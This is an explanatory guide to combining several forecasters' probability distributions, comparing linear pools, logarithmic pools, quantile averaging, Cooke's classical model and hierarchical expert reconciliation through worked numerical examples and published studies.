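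If the first forecaster's weight rises to three quarters, the linear pool keeps both peaks and raises the one near 30, while quantile averaging shifts the whole curve to a mean of 37.5 and narrows it to a standard deviation of 9.8. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021), which compares the two methods on a similar pair of normal curves, likens quantile averaging to moving and stretching the density.

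The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after the forecasters update on the same new evidence. If both forecasters see a new satellite image and update by Bayes' theorem, each multiplies their density by the same factor. Because the weights add up to 1, the pool is multiplied by that factor too. The linear pool and quantile averaging don't generally have this advantage.

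### How the family changes each pool

To see the effect of shape alone, suppose both forecasters say "around 30, plus or minus 10", but the analyst fits a normal curve to one forecast and a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom to the other.

| Pool of a normal and a t, both fitted to 20, 30 and 40 | Chance above 60 | Chance above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.41% | 0.036% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.38% | 0.018% |
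| Logarithmic | 0.05% | practically zero |

The t supplies 99% of the linear pool's probability above 60, so the heaviest-tailed member determines the pool's upper tail. Quantile averaging also produces a heavy tail, though a weaker one. In the logarithmic pool the thinner tail dominates, because multiplying by a density close to zero gives a result close to zero.

Hard limits have an even stronger effect on the logarithmic pool. Suppose the analyst gives the first forecaster a triangular distribution that ends at 20 and 40. The second forecaster thinks an index above 40 is 90% likely, but the logarithmic pool gives it zero probability, however small the first forecaster's weight. The linear pool with equal weights would still give it a 45% chance. If two people's ranges don't overlap, the product is zero everywhere and the logarithmic pool doesn't exist.

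Quantile averaging is the only one of the three methods whose result depends on whether you average the values or their logarithms. Lognormals fitted to 80% ranges of 20 to 40 and 40 to 80 have medians of 28.3 and 56.6. Averaging their percentiles directly gives a median of 42.4 and an 80% range of 30 to 60, while averaging the logarithms gives a median of 40 and a range of 28.3 to 56.6. These results are close, but for ranges of 20 to 40 and 200 to 400, the direct average is 110 to 220 and the logarithmic one is 63 to 126. When people disagree by a large factor, the higher forecast mostly determines the direct average.

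### Do pools come out too wide?

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different, calibrated probabilities for an event, such as rain, is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* extends the result to whole distributions. The linear pool's PIT, the cumulative probability it gives to the value that occurs, is the average of the individual PITs. If everyone is calibrated, each person's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their averages cluster around 0.5, which means the pool's ranges are too wide.

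The effect can be large. Suppose tomorrow's index is 45 plus independent contributions from wind and traffic, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. One forecaster knows only the exact wind contribution and the other knows only the exact traffic contribution, so both correctly state a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how often each 80% range contains the true index, both in this case and when the forecasters are overconfident and state a standard deviation of 5.

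| Stated standard deviation | Each forecaster alone | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 80% | 96% | 93% |
| 5 (overconfident) | 48% | 80% | 64% |

So the linear pool is too wide for calibrated forecasters but, in this example, almost exactly right for forecasters who are as overconfident as people often are. *Combining Predictive Distributions* suggests that this is one reason the linear pool works well in practice. Pooling corrects overconfidence only if people make different mistakes. Two forecasters who have both missed the same fire have nearly the same distribution, so averaging them adds little width.

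The example also shows a limit of all such formulas. If the two forecasters had talked to each other, they would have known the index exactly. *Combining Predictive Distributions* describes pooling the underlying information as the best strategy in theory, but usually impractical.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argued for averaging quantiles. They proved that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool, which averages probabilities, and always has a lower variance. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average also gave better forecasts of growth and inflation, both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) compares the two using other measures of spread and finds that the quantile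 average is narrower except in unusual cases.

Quantile averaging's lower variance helps only if the linear pool is too wide. According to Taylor and Meng (2023) in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, in the dispute over sea-level rise, and Colson and Cooke (2017) worried that quantile averaging makes overconfident experts look precise. Both groups based this concern on many studies of expert judgement, in which they found the linear pool noticeably more accurate.

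### Cooke's classical model

Most of that evidence comes from a method that Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, called the classical model. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity of interest and also for a set of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If sᵢ is the share of answers that actually fall in interval i and pᵢ the share that should, the test statistic for N questions is

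2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The analyst compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that an expert whose percentiles are right would show a gap at least that large. If an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls below the range three times, above it three times, and in each of the middle intervals twice, the statistic is 15.0 and the probability is about 0.002. Each expert's weight is proportional to this probability multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst keeps whichever subset of experts gives the combined distribution the best overall score.

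The model combines the experts' distributions with a linear pool, which needs a complete distribution from each expert, so it fills in the gaps around their three percentiles without assuming a family such as the normal. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' percentiles, and the true value if it is known, and extends it by 10% of its width at each end. The model then spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring points, which are that expert's percentiles and the ends of the range. For quantities that span orders of magnitude, it does this on a logarithmic scale.

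In the worked pair, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 17.2, 30 and 42.8 for the first forecaster and 34.3, 60 and 85.7 for the second. The combined range, 17.2 to 85.7, is 68.5 wide, and extending it by 10% of that width at each end gives 10.3 to 92.5. The first forecaster's top 5% is now spread evenly from 42.8 to 92.5, which gives a 4.3% chance of an index above 50, up from 0.5% with the normal curve. The tail reaches that far only because of the second forecaster's answer. The equally weighted pool gives an 8.1% chance of an index above 80, up from 5.0% with normal curves, but no chance of one above 92.5. On the logarithmic scale, the range would run from 14.6 to 100.6.

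This crude shape may do little harm in a study that needs only a central estimate and a 90% range. It estimates rare extremes poorly, because the added margin determines where the tail ends. Quantile averaging doesn't require the shape, because the analyst can average the three stated percentiles directly.

The model has a long record of use. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) lists its use during the volcanic eruption on Montserrat between 1995 and 2018, where it was a key decision-support procedure, and in the 2019 study of ice sheets and sea level.

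*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compares quantile averaging with two linear pools, one with equal weights and one with performance weights, on 49 of these studies. Quantile averaging produced the most informative distributions on average, but the test above rejected its accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies. The same test rejected the performance-weighted pool in three studies and the equally weighted pool in two.

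This is strong evidence against averaging experts' uncorrected quantiles. The evidence is weaker when forecasters' ranges are already about right. The test also measures only whether percentiles are accurate, while a scoring rule rewards a narrow forecast as well.

### Comparisons on scored forecasts

Taylor and Meng compared the methods on three kinds of forecast. The first came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where research teams submitted 23 percentiles for weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. These data cover 84 weeks from June 2020 for the nation, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The second came from surveys of economists up to 2023 by the Philadelphia Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB), and the third from four statistical models of hourly electricity prices.

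They also tested angular averaging, a compromise between quantile averaging and the linear pool. On a graph of the cumulative curves, quantile averaging averages horizontally, the linear pool averages vertically, and angular averaging averages along a slanted line, at an angle they estimated from past forecasts. The table shows how much better or worse than the linear pool each method scored on the CRPS or a close approximation to it.

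| Forecasts | Quantile averaging | Angular averaging |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, whole US | 5.5% better | 4.8% better |
| COVID-19 deaths, average over 52 series | 5.0% worse | 0.8% better |
| US growth | 0.2% worse | 0.6% better |
| US inflation | 1.4% better | 1.6% better |
| ECB growth | 1.3% worse | same |
| ECB inflation | 1.6% worse | same |
| ECB unemployment | 2.9% worse | 0.9% worse |
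| Electricity prices, four models | 1.2% worse | 0.4% better |

Quantile averaging did worse than the linear pool in six of the eight rows, including US growth, one of the two series on which Lichtendahl and colleagues had found it better. Most of the differences are too small to matter much to someone making a single forecast. The CRPS is also barely affected by the tails, where the two methods differ most. When Taylor and Meng scored individual percentiles, quantile averaging did better than the linear pool at the extreme upper percentiles of the COVID-19 forecasts, even though it did worse overall.

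Other choices mattered about as much. Weighting the COVID-19 teams by past accuracy made the linear pool 2.0% better on average over the 52 series. Leaving out the teams with the highest and lowest means before averaging probabilities made it 2.8% better, the best result of any method. Taking the median of the teams' distributions, which needs no past data, was 1.9% better than the linear pool.

Another way to correct a pool that is too wide is to transform it. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pooled cumulative probability through a beta distribution's cumulative curve, among the main alternatives to plain averaging. With both beta parameters equal to 2, a cumulative probability of 10% becomes 2.8%, and the worked pair's 80% range narrows from 23–73 to about 27–64. The parameters have to be estimated from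 past forecasts. In Taylor and Meng's test, this pool was 14.6% better than the plain one for the whole US but 1.4% worse on average over the 52 series, so the correction did not carry over well to the states.

The logarithmic pool has had fewer tests. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites Busetti's finding that quantile averaging beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. The linear pool turns biases in the forecasters' centres into unwarranted width.

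Howerton and colleagues looked at what the disagreement represents. They simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000 using four models that differed in how fast the disease spread and, in some versions, in whether immunity wore off. They scored the pooled forecasts against 1,000 simulated outcomes for each of ten possible futures.

In a simulated epidemic, at most 1,000 people are infected if immunity lasts, but the total can reach 1,500 to 2,000 if it wears off. Two models assumed lasting immunity and two assumed waning immunity. Quantile averaging combined their forecasts into a distribution that peaked between 1,000 and 1,500, a range neither pair predicted. The linear pool kept both possibilities and scored better than quantile averaging on 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the height of the first wave, which waning immunity barely affects, quantile averaging scored better on 54% of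 them. Its share rose to 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

The researchers chose the truth in these simulations, so the percentages have no direct bearing on real epidemics, but the reasoning applies widely. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a recent guide, draws the same distinction between the linear pool, which keeps the differences between forecasters, and quantile averaging, which cancels them as if they were sampling error. If one person expects smoke and an index of 100 to 200 while another expects clear air and 20 to 40, quantile averaging gives 60 to 120, a range that both consider unlikely.

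### Treating the experts' answers as data

Experts who share a background tend to give similar answers, so seven consultants who agree may provide little more information than two. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a statistical model with several levels instead of averaging. Each expert's median varies around a median for their group, and the groups' medians vary around an overall one. The model treats the gaps between the median and the two outer percentiles in the same way, on a logarithmic scale so that they can't become negative.

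Fitting the model produces thousands of plausible sets of three overall percentiles. For each set, the program fits a shifted log-logistic distribution and draws one value from it, and the values together form the combined distribution. The value of a shifted log-logistic at cumulative probability p is

Q(p) = μ + (σ/γ) × [(p/(1 − p))^γ − 1]

where μ is the median, σ the scale and γ the skew. Simple formulas give all three parameters from the percentiles. For 20, 30 and 45 as the 10th, 50th and 90th,

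γ = ln(10/15) / ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.185

and σ is 5.5. The curve starts at μ − σ/γ, which is exactly zero here, and gives a 5.9% chance of an index above 50. When the outer percentiles are equally far from the median, γ is zero and the distribution becomes the ordinary logistic.

When the left side is longer, the curve has a ceiling instead of a floor. For 20, 30 and 35, the curve stops at 40, a limit no forecaster stated. Wilson and colleagues suspect that such a ceiling caused an odd lower tail in one of their results.

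They tested the method on a study in which 11 experts on embankment dams had answered 11 calibration questions. Every expert's ranges were too narrow. The new method's combined distributions were much wider, and every true answer fell within their main body. The best expert's average log density at the true answer was −2.78, compared with −1.70 for an equally weighted linear pool and −0.68 for the new method (higher is better). The new method's density at the true answer was therefore typically 2.8 times the pool's.

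Wilson and colleagues then applied the new method to 45 studies from the Delft database, without sorting the experts into groups. The probability that the new method has a better average log score was 0.999 against equal weights but only 0.66 against the classical model. The second figure only weakly supports their conclusion that the new method outperforms the classical model. The new method's practical advantage is that it needs no calibration questions, which take time to write and answer.

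### When each person has given only a phrase

Verbal forecasts usually come without a track record or calibration questions. Before combining them, the analyst should turn each phrase into its own distribution, using the same questions as for a single forecaster. Misreading a margin changes the logarithmic pool much more than the linear pool or quantile averaging. Suppose the first forecaster's 10 actually meant the margin of a 95% range and the second's 20 meant one standard deviation. The linear pool's standard deviation rises only from 19.4 to 20.9, and quantile averaging's from 11.7 to 12.6, but the logarithmic pool's mean falls from 36 to 31.8 and its standard deviation from 9.9 to 7.0. This pool is the wrong choice for loosely worded forecasts because it is sensitive to margins and to the analyst's choice of distribution family.

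The best use of extra time is to ask each person for their reasons. Wilson and colleagues describe a formal version of this, the probabilistic Delphi method, in which experts see each other's answers and reasons without names and then revise their own numbers, usually over two or three rounds. For two people, one email may be enough. If the second forecaster has seen a smoke warning that the first hasn't, the first may change their mind.

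If they still disagree, the choice of pooling method should depend on why. The linear pool suits people who expect different situations, such as smoke or no smoke, and its weights should then be the probabilities of those situations. Quantile averaging suits people who have the same information but read it slightly differently. Without a record of past accuracy, equal weights are sensible.

Taylor and Meng suggest that an analyst who can't tell which case applies use a distribution whose standard deviation is midway between those of the linear pool and the quantile average. On the COVID-19 forecasts, this scored 0.4% worse than the linear pool and clearly better than quantile averaging. For the worked pair, this distribution has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of about 15.6. A lognormal with those values has an 80% range of 28 to 65 and a 0.5% chance of an index above 100.

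The wind and traffic example also suggests using the linear pool when people's ranges are left as stated, and a method that gives a narrower combined distribution when the analyst has already widened each range to correct for overconfidence.

With five or more people, taking the median at each percentile protects against a misunderstanding or a wild guess. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Suppose five people say "30, plus or minus 10", "25, plus or minus 5", "35, plus or minus 10", "30, plus or minus 15" and "100, plus or minus 20". The medians of their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 20, 30 and 45, while the averages are 32, 44 and 56. The analyst should still ask the fifth person why they said 100, since they may know something the others don't, such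 as that there has been a fire.
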